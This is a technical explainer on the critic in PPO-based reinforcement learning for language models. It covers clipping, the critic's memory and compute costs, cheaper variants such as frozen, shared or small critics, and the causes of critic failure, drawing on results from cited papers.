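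Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, found that clipping made little difference when they used RLHF to train models of about 7 billion parameters on summarisation and dialogue. Clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time per batch on average, and turning it off for both the policy and the critic did not make the reward curves meaningfully worse. When they also removed the ratio itself, with λ = 1, the results if anything improved slightly. They argue that a pretrained and fine-tuned model changes slowly from one update to the next because it already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. The experiments used short texts and measured the reward model's score, so they show only that clipping was unnecessary in that setting.

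Clip fractions from different programs may not be comparable. The code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts every token whose ratio lies outside the clipping range, including those in the second and third rows of the table above, which still have a gradient. Its clip fraction therefore overstates how often clipping blocks an update.

Some newer methods apply one ratio to the whole answer, which makes clipping depend on the answer's length. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) measured this with an 8-billion-parameter model and methods that use no critic. With the plain ratio, which is the product of the token ratios, clipping became more frequent as answers grew longer, especially among short and medium ones. With GSPO, which uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, it became less frequent. Both trends are expected if the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently around zero,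 because their sum over n tokens then typically grows as √n, while their mean shrinks as 1/√n. The same ε can therefore be strict or loose depending on how an implementation forms the ratio.

### A wrong advantage passes through

Clipping depends on the ratio and the sign of the estimated advantage, with no check on whether that sign is correct. In the earlier four-token example, a critic error gave a good token an advantage of −0.1 at λ = 0, so PPO would make it less likely. If the updates continue, clipping removes the token's gradient once its ratio falls below 0.8, just as it would for a bad token.

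The next batch has a new π_old, so the ratio starts again at 1. If the critic repeats its error and each batch cuts the token's probability by a fifth, ten batches take it from 50% to about 5%. Clipping slows the damage within each batch but doesn't limit the total. The KL penalty discourages drift over the whole run, but it penalises useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Clipping has no effect when PPO makes only one update per fresh batch. Every ratio is 1 when the program computes the gradient, so the clipped and unclipped terms are equal, and any positive ε gives the same update. *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* (2024), which describes training a language model this way, notes that clipping is then redundant. When PPO makes several updates per batch, clipping doesn't limit the first one either. The size of that update depends on the advantages,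 the learning rate and any cap on the gradient, and the ratio can reflect a large change in the policy only after the update.

Clipping can act even at the first update if π_old comes from the machines that generated the answers, because some ratios then already differ from 1. Lambert explains that large systems often generate answers on separate machines, which may hold slightly older weights. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software can compute different probabilities. Clipping still responds to the size of the mismatch, regardless of the quality of the advantages.

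Ahmadian and colleagues also varied λ, and the reward fell steadily as they lowered it from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, probably because of bias from the critic. In their setting, how the advantages were computed affected the result far more than clipping the ratio did.

Even with a correct critic, the advantages can only be as good as the reward. When Zheng and colleagues ran ordinary PPO, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be correspondingly better. The policy had learned to produce patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

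Checking the direction of an update requires information from outside the clipped objective. Shu and colleagues compared each rollout's gradient with one computed from a validation set of human-preferred solutions, and discarded rollouts whose gradients pointed the opposite way. Across five models, this raised exact-match accuracy on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K by about 6 to 13 percentage points over standard PPO. The accuracy gain doesn't measure how many of the discarded rollouts had wrong advantages, because the filter also removes correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. The method also used the validation solutions, which standard PPO did not have.

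## How much memory and computation does the critic take?

For a policy of 7 billion parameters, a critic of the same size takes up about 44% of the memory that PPO's four networks need and about 40% of the computation, excluding answer generation. Both figures come from counting bytes and operations. Measured savings from shrinking or removing the critic are usually smaller, because a running system also uses memory and time for other things.

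### Counting the bytes

A network that only produces outputs has to store its weights, which take 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format. Training with the Adam optimiser in mixed precision, where most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, takes 16 bytes per parameter, according to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on memory use in large training runs. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises these 16 bytes as follows.

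| Item | Bytes per parameter | For 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 GB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 14 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Training keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number. Adam keeps one running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient.

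The policy and the critic therefore take 112 GB each. The reference model and the reward model, which aren't trained, take 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, and the critic takes 44% of it. Even if the critic starts as an exact copy of the reward model, it needs eight times as much memory.

The critic also needs memory for its own activations, the intermediate results that a network stores during a forward pass (from input to output) so that the backward pass can compute gradients. The policy needs a cache when it generates text, so that it doesn't reprocess the whole text for every new token. In a model with 32 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, a standard cache takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 0.5 MB, per token. For 128 answers of 1,000 tokens each, that is 67 GB. The critic needs no such cache, because it reads finished answers in a single pass. If the cache shares memory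 with the four networks, the critic's share of the total falls from 44% to 35%.

### Does the critic double the memory?

*MemFactory* (2026), which describes software for training agents that manage their own memory, repeats the common claim that a critic comparable in size to the policy "effectively doubles the training memory footprint". The critic does double the memory for the networks being trained, from 112 to 224 GB, but it brings the total for all four networks to 252 GB, which is 1.8 times the 140 GB needed without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that dropping the critic saves close to half the run's memory, which is consistent with the 44% saving here (112 of 252 GB).

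How much the critic adds to memory use depends on which other models the run needs. If a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, the run needs no reward model. Many such runs also omit the KL penalty, so they don't need a reference model either. That leaves only the policy and the critic, so the critic doubles the memory used for models.

Developers abandoned the critic for two reasons, according to *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). It took too much memory and computation, and its estimates seemed too unreliable to justify the effort. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that methods without a critic now dominate.

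### Counting the operations

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass. Write P for the number of parameters and T for the number of tokens in the batch. If PPO goes through the batch once, it needs

- 2PT for the policy's old token probabilities,
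- 2PT for the critic's predictions,
- 6PT to train the policy,
- 6PT to train the critic.

The critic accounts for 8PT of the 16PT total, or half. A reference model and a reward model each add a forward pass, which raises the total to 20PT and lowers the critic's share to 40%.

This count leaves out generation, which takes relatively few operations but a lot of time, because the policy writes each answer one token at a time. Li and colleagues timed PPO with a policy and a critic of 4 billion parameters each, on eight A100 processors, with 1,024 answers per step. The median step took 582 seconds. Generation took 181 seconds, training the policy took 160 and training the critic took 151. The critic's predictions took another 38, so the critic used 189 seconds, or 32% of the step. Longer answers tend to reduce the critic's share if generation slows down more than training does.

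Warming up the critic takes extra computation before the policy starts learning, because the critic needs rollouts to train on. In their main run, Yang and colleagues used a critic already trained on a separate set of about 14,600 terminal tasks.

### Why is the critic usually as large as the policy?

One reason is convenience. The critic normally starts from the weights of the policy or the reward model, and so it inherits their size.

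The other reason is that predicting a score from half an answer requires understanding the answer. The experiments in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) use very small models and avoid PPO because a critic of that size predicts values too poorly. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) paired a policy of 8 billion parameters with a critic of 0.6 billion. The policy improved, but less than with a full-size critic. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to sparse rewards and to the small critic's unfamiliarity with the long chains of reasoning that larger models produce.

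The critic can be smaller than the policy, however. Ouyang and colleagues used a critic of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, the critic would take 96 GB and the policy 2,800 GB, so the critic would add about 3% to the memory the policy takes.

*SPPO* (2026) pairs a policy of 7 billion parameters with a critic of 1.5 billion, which reduces the critic's memory from 112 GB to 24 GB. The critic also has an easier task, because it predicts the chance of success from the prompt alone. Its predictions correlated with measured success rates at 0.64, but they can't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an answer, so every token in the answer receives the same advantage.

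### One set of weights for several networks

*Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early approach that kept the critic at full size but had it share most of its weights with the other networks. It built on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a network's weights and trains small extra matrices called adapters. Only the adapters need gradients and optimiser memory. In the paper's ordinary LoRA version of PPO, the four networks of 7 billion parameters each took 53.2 GB in total, close to the 56 GB that four frozen copies would need by the count above. The critic therefore already took only about a quarter of model memory.

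Santacroce and colleagues' Hydra-PPO keeps a single copy of the network. They first train it with two output layers, one for the next token and one for the reward, then add one set of adapters for the policy and another for the critic. With the adapters switched off, the network serves as both the reference model and the reward model. Model memory fell to 15.9 GB. They used the freed memory to process four answers at a time instead of one, and the time per answer fell 65%, from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds.

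Santacroce and colleagues also tried sharing one set of adapters between the policy and the critic. This saved a further 1.6 GB and some time, but the answers became much worse. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the average win rate fell from 55.5% with separate adapters to 46.5% with shared ones, lower than the 48.5% the model achieved before reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues had also found earlier that separate networks earn more reward.

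Hydra-PPO did better than ordinary LoRA on average with the 7-billion-parameter model. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model it did worse, at 52.3% against 56.6%, perhaps because a small network has too little capacity to model both language and reward. The gain at 7 billion may partly come from a better reward model, as Santacroce and colleagues point out, so it doesn't show that sharing weights helps in itself. They never ran PPO training all the weights, because it took too many computing resources, so their comparison doesn't show how much quality is lost by using adapters.

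### Two small critics

Because a single small critic wasn't good enough, Liu and colleagues added a second one and averaged the two predictions. This helped little at first, because both critics started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same answers. They therefore made nearly the same errors, and averaging only helps when errors differ. Liu and colleagues then divided the answers to each prompt between the critics, so that both saw every prompt but never the same answer. This made the predictions differ more, and their average guided the policy better. Using more than two critics added computation without a proportional gain.

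In their largest test, Liu and colleagues used two critics of 1.7 billion parameters each to guide a policy of 14 billion. At 16 bytes per parameter, the two critics take 54 GB, compared with 224 GB for one critic the size of the policy. This reduces the total for the policy and critics by 38%. Liu and colleagues report that peak memory fell by 20% and each step took about 20 seconds less.

They also report better results than ordinary PPO on mathematics benchmarks, by more than 6% for a policy of 4 billion parameters and about 3% for policies of 8 and 14 billion. These gains do not come from the small critics alone, because the complete method also leaves out the advantages at points where the two critics agree most closely, on the theory that the policy has little left to learn there. In one test that reused each batch heavily, this change alone added about 6 points. The method also requires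 the policy to generate several answers to every prompt, so that they can be divided between the critics.

### A critic trained beforehand and then frozen

Freezing the critic keeps its predictions but removes the memory and computation needed to train it. In the 7-billion-parameter example, its memory falls from 112 to 14 GB and its computation from 8PT to 2PT.

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called Decoupled Value Policy Optimization. It trains a value model on the same preference data that would otherwise train a reward model, and freezes it before the policy starts to learn. The value model replaces both the critic and the reward model. Training it takes about as much computation as training a reward model, so the method needs no extra preparation. The three remaining networks take 140 GB by the 16-byte count, the same as PPO without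 a critic.

Huang and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026. They compared it with PPO and with GRPO, which uses a group baseline, on eight A100 GPUs.

| Policy and method | Memory per processor | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, PPO | 78.96 GB | 70.24 s |
| 8 billion, frozen value model | 60.49 GB | 48.00 s |
| 8 billion, GRPO | 64.35 GB | 57.93 s |
| 3 billion, PPO | 41.43 GB | 23.00 s |
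| 3 billion, frozen value model | 27.50 GB | 13.00 s |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 28.20 GB | 22.17 s |

The byte count predicts a saving of 44% for both alternatives, but the actual savings were smaller. The frozen value model saved 23% at 8 billion parameters and 34% at 3 billion, while GRPO saved 19% and 32%. The 30–40% saving that Huang and colleagues give in their introduction therefore holds only for the smaller model. GRPO saved less time than the frozen value model, at least partly because it generated five answers to each prompt.

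The frozen value model performed about as well as PPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, when both started from an 8-billion-parameter base model that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned on examples. It scored 11.8 to PPO's 11.7. The gap was larger when both started from a finished chat model of the same size, with the frozen value model scoring 39.2 and PPO 36.3.

Once the preference data are fixed, training a critic during the run adds no new information about which finished answers people prefer, which is the argument for freezing it. But the value of an unfinished answer changes with the policy, and new rollouts contain information about that change. Huang and colleagues partly allow for this by giving the value model samples of a policy's behaviour as an extra input. They also acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail if conditions change a lot during training. Their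 method uses the value model's output directly as the advantage, so its errors can bias the gradient. An outdated critic is less risky in ordinary PPO at λ = 1, where the observed return corrects the estimate.

Li and colleagues froze a critic from an earlier PPO run on mathematics problems and used it as the baseline and, after a correction, as the reward. By their count, memory for model states fell by 44%, but measured peak memory fell by only 29%, or 9.4 GB per processor. A step took 421 seconds instead of 582. Accuracy on two mathematics competitions averaged 47.2–47.4% over the runs, compared with 48.3% for ordinary PPO with the same limit on answer length.

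Preparing their frozen critic took an earlier run of 901 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour), while freezing it saved 107 GPU-hours over 300 steps. If the whole earlier run is attributed to the critic, it would take more than eight such 300-step runs to save as much computation as the earlier run used. But the earlier run also produced the starting policy, so the critic's share is smaller.

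Using the critic as a reward also caused a problem with length, because it scored longer answers lower even when they were equally correct. In an early run that used its raw score, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Li and colleagues fixed this by correcting the score for length and converting it to 0 or 1. In the runs that stayed healthy, the frozen critic kept distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones about equally well, but the best cut-off for the conversion moved between 0.33 and 0.64. A critic may therefore rank answers well long after its predictions stop being accurate as probabilities.

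### Splitting the memory and taking turns

The remaining methods leave the critic unchanged but change where its data are stored. *ZeRO* introduces techniques that split a network's stored data across processors. The first stage splits the optimiser's data (the 32-bit weights and running averages), the second also splits the gradients, and the third also splits the 16-bit weights. For the 7-billion-parameter example on eight processors, each processor must hold the following, assuming that the third stage also splits the two frozen networks.

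| What the processors split | With the critic | Without the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 252 GB | 140 GB |
| Optimiser data | 105 GB | 66.5 GB |
| Optimiser data and gradients | 80.5 GB | 54.25 GB |
| Everything | 31.5 GB | 17.5 GB |

On processors with 80 GB, the system without a critic fits after the first stage, at least before counting activations, but the system with a critic needs the third. The third stage adds communication because each processor must fetch the weights it lacks whenever it uses the network. With eight processors, each receives seven-eighths of 14 GB, or 12.25 GB, for a single pass through the critic.

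Another option is to move data into the computer's main memory, which is larger but slower. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) reports that this lets one processor train a model ten times larger. Offloading suits PPO because the critic is idle for much of each step. If the policy and the critic train in turn, and the waiting network's data is moved to main memory, the processors hold at most 112 GB of data for training at a time instead of 224 GB. The critic then adds nothing to peak memory use on the processors, but the transfers take time and the two networks can no longer train simultaneously.

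They can do so if the critic has its own processors, but those processors have little to do while the policy generates text. Li and colleagues found that the critic was active for only about a third of the step. *HybridFlow* (2024) describes software that can place the networks on the same or different processors and searches for the best arrangement for the given hardware and model sizes. It also rearranges the policy's weights between training and generation without storing duplicates.

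### T1, a current system with a full-size critic

The terminal agent T1, which Yang and colleagues described in September 2026, uses a critic with 122 billion parameters, the same as its policy. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks. Each token uses about 10 billion parameters, but the processors must store all 122 billion, so memory is a tighter limit than computing speed.

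Yang and colleagues budget 18 bytes per parameter, 6 for weights and gradients and 12 for the optimiser, which comes to about 2.2 terabytes for each network. Each of their processors has 95 GiB (102 GB) of usable memory, so one network would need at least 22 processors, without counting activations, and both together would need about twice as many. To avoid this doubling, the two networks use the same processors at different times, so each only has to fit by itself.

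The first attempt to train both networks stopped during the critic's forward pass, on a processor whose memory was already more than 95% full. Yang and colleagues then worked out a formula for the memory each processor needs, so that they could reject unworkable arrangements before starting a run. According to the formula, the optimiser memory per processor depends only on the number of processors, so rearranging the experts cannot reduce it. Splitting the experts less finely doubled the memory for weights and gradients.

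The critic's output takes much less memory than the policy's. For every token, the critic outputs a single number, while the policy outputs a number for each of 248,320 possible next tokens, which takes about 1 MB. For a text of 84,000 tokens, the policy's output takes 83 GB, and Yang and colleagues had to split long texts across more processors to make room for it.

Updating the policy and the critic in turn makes each step longer. Each step of T1's training took about 57 minutes, including about 41 minutes to update the two networks. If the critic's update took about as long as the policy's, as it did for Li and colleagues, it accounted for roughly 20 minutes of every step.

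## Why do critics fail even when there is only one reward?

A critic can ruin a training run even when the only reward is for a correct final answer. Researchers have traced such failures to the critic's starting weights, the size of the rewards, the loss the critic minimises and the answers it learns from. All of these faults can also occur when developers add several rewards together, and developers might then mistakenly blame the combination.

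### A critic that starts as a reward model

Starting the critic from the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues did, became common practice. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this can make training fail when responses contain long chains of reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With λ = 0.95 and a critic that started as a reward model, the policy's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it gave the policy no incentive to write shorter responses.

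A reward model learns to score only finished answers, and it tends to score less complete text lower. When it serves as a critic, its predictions therefore rise as the answer grows, whether or not the new tokens improve it. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by position and found that they were most inflated for the earliest tokens. They concluded that the policy came to favour early tokens and so wrote shorter answers.

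The earlier example of a constant critic error suggests a more exact mechanism. In that example, predictions that were too high made ending the answer look worse than continuing. Here the predictions for unfinished text are too low, so stopping looks better.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to warm up the critic before the policy starts to learn. They hold the policy fixed, sample answers from it and train the critic on the observed returns. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, as its predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly. They think the critic learns which tokens matter during the slow phase, so a very short warm-up would miss most of the benefit. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 20.6% with a warm-up of 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the longest warm-up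 overfitted the critic. They advise continuing the warm-up until both the loss and the explained variance are low, but by the usual definition a good critic has a high explained variance.

Their full method, VC-PPO, also trains the critic with λ = 1 while the policy uses a lower value. With a context of 8,000 tokens, it raised accuracy from 5.6% to 41.9%. Their introduction reports a larger gain, from 5.6% to 49.0%, but that compares ordinary PPO at 8,000 tokens with VC-PPO at 16,000. Accuracy also varied with the policy's λ, and was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1, whereas in *Start Classifying* the policy did best with λ = 1.

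Yuan and colleagues don't report a score for removing only the warm-up, but a follow-up from the same company, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), does. Yue and colleagues combined a 50-step warm-up with six other changes to PPO, then removed them one at a time. The scores below are average accuracies on the 2024 AIME.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without the critic warm-up | 11 |
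| Without separate λ for policy and critic | 33 |
| Without adjusting the policy's λ to answer length | 45 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

Removing any of the other four changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. Without the warm-up, training collapsed as it did with ordinary PPO, with the policy no longer reasoning before it answered. The adjustment for length sets the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(0.05l) for an answer of l tokens, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The advantage estimate therefore depends mainly on residuals from roughly a twentieth of the answer, whatever its length. The full method scored 60 to 61 in each of three runs, so a gap of 49 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

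Zheng and colleagues had found two years earlier that the critic's starting point hardly mattered. When they trained a dialogue model with 7 billion parameters, they got similar results whether the critic started from the reward model or from the fine-tuned language model with a new, random value head. They did find that a warm-up made training steadier, and they recommended it as a general practice.

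Answer length may explain the difference. In a short answer, the final score loses less of its weight before it reaches the early tokens, so the critic can correct its poor initial estimates before the policy has changed much. Zheng and colleagues also used a KL penalty and limited the rewards, whereas Yuan and colleagues used no KL penalty. Neither group varied answer length alone, so the length explanation remains a guess. Both groups' results support warming up the critic.

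### Rewards that are too large

The squared-error loss makes the critic sensitive to the size of rewards. Suppose the critic predicts 1 for three answers, which then score 0, 2 and 9. The errors are 1, 1 and 8, and the gradient from each answer is proportional to its error. If the critic's features are similar for all three, the last answer produces a gradient on the value head eight times as large as either of the others.

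Reward models have no built-in maximum, so such outliers can occur. In an ordinary PPO run, Zheng and colleagues saw the distribution of rewards drift away from where it began and grow a long tail, as the policy found patterns that the reward model overrated. Their remedy was to normalise each reward and then limit it:

r̃ = clip( (r − mean) / standard deviation, −δ, δ ).

Dividing by a standard deviation without the limit made little difference. Adding the limit made training steadier, although a tight limit of δ = 0.3 probably only delayed the collapse, since the warning signs kept rising. Looser limits let the policy change more and earn higher rewards, but human judges did not reliably find the higher-reward answers better. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest combining a loose limit with other constraints, such as a KL penalty.

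When the reward is bounded, all answers that score above the bound receive the same reward, so the policy can't learn which of them is best. The bound is still useful, partly because the policy gains nothing by raising its score from a flawed reward model any further. Zheng and colleagues measured the whole training run and not the critic's accuracy, so the bound may have helped the policy as much as the critic. Large rewards also can't explain the failures on mathematics, where the reward has only two values.

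### Predictions that stay flat within an answer

A critic may learn which answers will succeed and still miss the points at which they succeed or fail. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They estimated the true value at 19 points in each of 64 answers to mathematics problems by having the policy continue from each point at least 128 times. The true chance of success often rose or fell sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's prediction hardly moved, and sometimes it moved the wrong way.

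One cause they propose lies in the loss. With γ = λ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, every token in an answer has the same target. If v̄ is the average of the predictions v₁ to v_T, the loss for one answer splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)².

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so the loss penalises any variation. In the earlier four-token example, the predictions were 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8 and the score was 1. The loss was 0.383, of which 0.331 came from the average being too low and 0.052 from the variation.

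With enough data, the squared error favours the true values over flat predictions. In the Australian example, a critic that always predicted 5 would have no loss on "The capital is Canberra" but a large one on "The capital is Sydney". The two answers share their opening words, so the best prediction is 4 until the city appears, then 5 for Canberra or 3 for Sydney. In practice, though, the policy rarely writes the same long passage twice, so the critic usually sees only one outcome for each passage and can reduce its loss by recognising promising answers as a whole.

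The other proposed cause is that neighbouring tokens update the critic in almost the same way. The text before token 500 differs from the text before token 501 by a single token, so the critic's internal features and gradients are nearly identical at the two positions. Li, Yan and colleagues measured this similarity and found that it declined as the distance between tokens grew. Thousands of similar gradients push all the predictions in an answer in the same direction.

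They also trained critics on FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. As the grid grew, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. The training settings stayed the same, so the critic in a larger grid may have had too little experience of each square.

At λ = 1, a critic whose predictions are flat across an answer gives every token nearly the same advantage. This doesn't bias the policy gradient, but it removes one of the main reasons for having a critic. Flat predictions do more harm at lower λ, because they produce residuals close to zero everywhere except at the last token, and that residual adds little to the advantages of tokens near the start of a long answer.

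Li, Yan and colleagues address this with SP³O, which trains the critic at only a few points in each answer. The standard version uses the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus one at 95% in answers of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token. Its squared error against the true values fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three main points. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

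Tests with different numbers of points only partly support the explanation. Three, four or eight points worked well, while 16 or 64 did little better than ordinary PPO. But three random points gave 36.6% accuracy, slightly worse than training on every token. The closest two of those points are on average an eighth of the answer apart, or hundreds of tokens in a long answer, so overlap between neighbours can't be why they failed. Training the critic near the end of the answer may explain part of the benefit. When Li, Yan and colleagues removed the extra point at 95%, accuracy fell from 45.6% to 44.1% and the policy repeated itself far more.

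### Replacing squared error with classification

*Start Classifying* changes how the critic learns to predict its targets, but keeps the targets and the policy update the same. The critic divides the range of possible returns into 101 bins and assigns a probability to each. Its prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. In training, each observed return is converted into a narrow bell curve over the nearby bins, and the critic learns to match that curve using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

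With a reward of 0 or 1, the prediction that minimises squared error is the true chance of success, so squared error has the right target. The argument for classification is that it brings the critic closer to that target in practice. One plausible reason is that the squared-error gradient grows with the error, while the cross-entropy gradient for the 101 outputs is the difference between two probability distributions, so its length is at most √2. Classification may also help because one answer's gradient can combine several directions of change in the critic's features, whereas under squared error it can change them in only one direction.

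In the earlier comparison with true chances of success, this critic was more accurate than the ordinary one, especially where success was unlikely. Its error score there was 0.121, against 0.296. The policy also improved. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

| Critic | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
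| Squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Two bins, success and failure | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| Many bins, target in one bin | 14.9% | 43.6% |
| Many bins, target split between two | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| Many bins, bell-curve target | 18.7% | 48.1% |

*Start Classifying* argues from these results that the smooth target matters, since neither two bins nor many bins with a sharp target raised the average accuracy. However, the results in the third and fourth rows differ by 2.7 points, even though putting the target in one bin and splitting it between two neighbours are almost the same task when every return is 0 or 1. Some of the 2.9-point gain over squared error may therefore be variation between runs. Gains of 1.9 points with a different 4-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points on a search task make it less likely that the improvement is due to chance alone.

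Distributional critics try to predict the whole spread of returns. *Start Classifying* describes one example, DisPPO, which predicts quantiles, the levels that given shares of the returns fall below. The policy gradient for average reward needs only the mean, but predicting the whole spread can make the mean easier to learn or let developers train a policy to avoid risk.

### How noisy returns take over the critic's updates

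Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, examined which prompts drive the critic's training. Suppose the value head computes V = w·h, where h is the critic's features for a text and w is the value head's weights. For an observed return R, the loss ½(V − R)² has the gradient

g = (V − R)h.

Let μ be the true value, the average return from that text. The error splits into V − R = (V − μ) + (μ − R), and its square is

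(V − R)² = (V − μ)² + 2(V − μ)(μ − R) + (μ − R)².

Over repeated rollouts from the same text, V − μ stays fixed and μ − R averages zero. The middle term therefore vanishes on average, which leaves

E‖g‖² = ‖h‖² [ (V − μ)² + Var(R) ].

The first term in the brackets is the critic's prediction error and the second is noise in the returns. Because of this noise, even a perfect critic still gets large gradients, which cancel over many rollouts but not within a single batch.

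As the critic becomes more accurate, its updates depend more on the noisiest prompts. For example, suppose the returns for two prompts have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.3, and the critic's estimate of the mean return is off by 0.1 for both. If the feature vectors have the same length, the average squared gradients are proportional to 0.0125 and 0.1, a ratio of 8. Once the critic estimates both means correctly, they are proportional to 0.0025 and 0.09, a ratio of 36.

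Zhou and colleagues examined 512 answers at each of three stages of a coding run and found that prompts with more variable returns produced larger gradients. This pattern was stronger at the later stages. On mathematics, the results varied more between stages.

EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns, estimated from the 16 or 32 answers the policy generates for it. This makes the noise term 1 for every prompt. A minimum standard deviation keeps prompts with identical returns from getting an enormous weight.

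If the true standard deviation were known, this weighting would not change the best prediction for each prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it from the same answers that train the critic can introduce bias. Suppose the true chance of success is 10% and the policy writes 16 answers with rewards of 0 or 1. Under their settings, a group with no successes gets about twice the weight of a group with one, so the best prediction falls to about 7%. At λ = 1, this error affects only the baseline.

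EasyPPO also splits each batch into four mini-batches for the critic. PPO programs usually cap the length of the gradient, and one extreme answer can make the gradient so long that the cap shrinks the contribution of every other answer in its mini-batch. In a batch of 512 answers, the split limits this effect to the 128 answers in one mini-batch. However, smaller mini-batches also give noisier gradients. In tests with 1 to 16 mini-batches, using more of them brought the explained variance above zero sooner, but four or eight gave the highest explained variance later in the run.

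### What happens when training drops unfinished answers

Training runs set a maximum answer length. An answer that reaches it is cut off and usually scores badly, even if its reasoning was sound so far. Some developers therefore leave these answers out of the policy's update. Zhou and colleagues show that if the answers are also left out of the critic's update, training no longer pushes the policy to finish.

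The proof treats each answer as a single action. Let P be the probability that the policy completes its answer. A critic that sees only completed answers learns their average reward,

V_C = Σ π(y)R(y) / P,

where the sum runs over completed answers y. The quotient rule gives

∇V_C = Σ ∇π(y)R(y) / P − V_C ∇P / P.

Since ∇P is the sum of ∇π(y) over the same answers, the two terms combine:

∇V_C = Σ ∇π(y)(R(y) − V_C) / P = E[ (R − V_C) ∇log π(y) | completed ].

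The last expression is the policy's average update, so training raises the average reward of the answers that finish, regardless of how many finish.

Suppose truncated answers score 0, and the policy completes 80% of its answers with an average score of 0.5, so its overall average is 0.4. If it later completes only 20%, with an average of 0.7, the filtered objective, which counts only completed answers, rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the overall average falls to 0.14.

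EasyPPO leaves truncated answers out of the policy's update but still trains the critic on them. The critic therefore predicts V, the average score of all answers, instead of V_C, the average score of completed ones. This adds the term (V_C − V)∇log P to the policy's update, where P is the probability that an answer finishes. The term pushes the policy towards finishing whenever completed answers score better than truncated ones. If truncated answers score 0, it equals (1 − P)V_C ∇log P, whereas the ordinary policy gradient, on the same scale, contains V_C ∇log P. The push towards finishing therefore strengthens as truncation becomes more common, from a fifth of its normal strength when 80% of answers finish to four-fifths when 20% do.

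Zhou and colleagues compared ways of handling truncated answers on coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Excluding truncated answers from both the policy's and the critic's updates improved the completed answers, but nearly all answers ended up truncated. Including them in both updates made the reward collapse repeatedly. Excluding them only from the policy's update worked best, but truncation still surged near step 160, so EasyPPO also changes the critic's loss and mini-batches.

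### How strong is the evidence for EasyPPO?

Zhou and colleagues trained models from the Qwen3.5-9B family on three tasks: coding problems with graded scores (FrontierCS), competition mathematics (AIME 2024), and questions that require several rounds of search (Search-R1). Every method had a 30-step critic warm-up. The table gives each method's best validation score.

| Method | Coding | Mathematics | Search |
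|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, truncated answers dropped for the policy only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| PPO with the critic from *Start Classifying* | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
| VAPO, without one of its seven changes | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO beat ordinary PPO by 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points. Each of the other methods collapsed on at least one task, despite the warm-up. The critic from *Start Classifying* again beat ordinary PPO on search but did worse on the other two tasks, so its advantage seems to depend on the task or the rest of the set-up.

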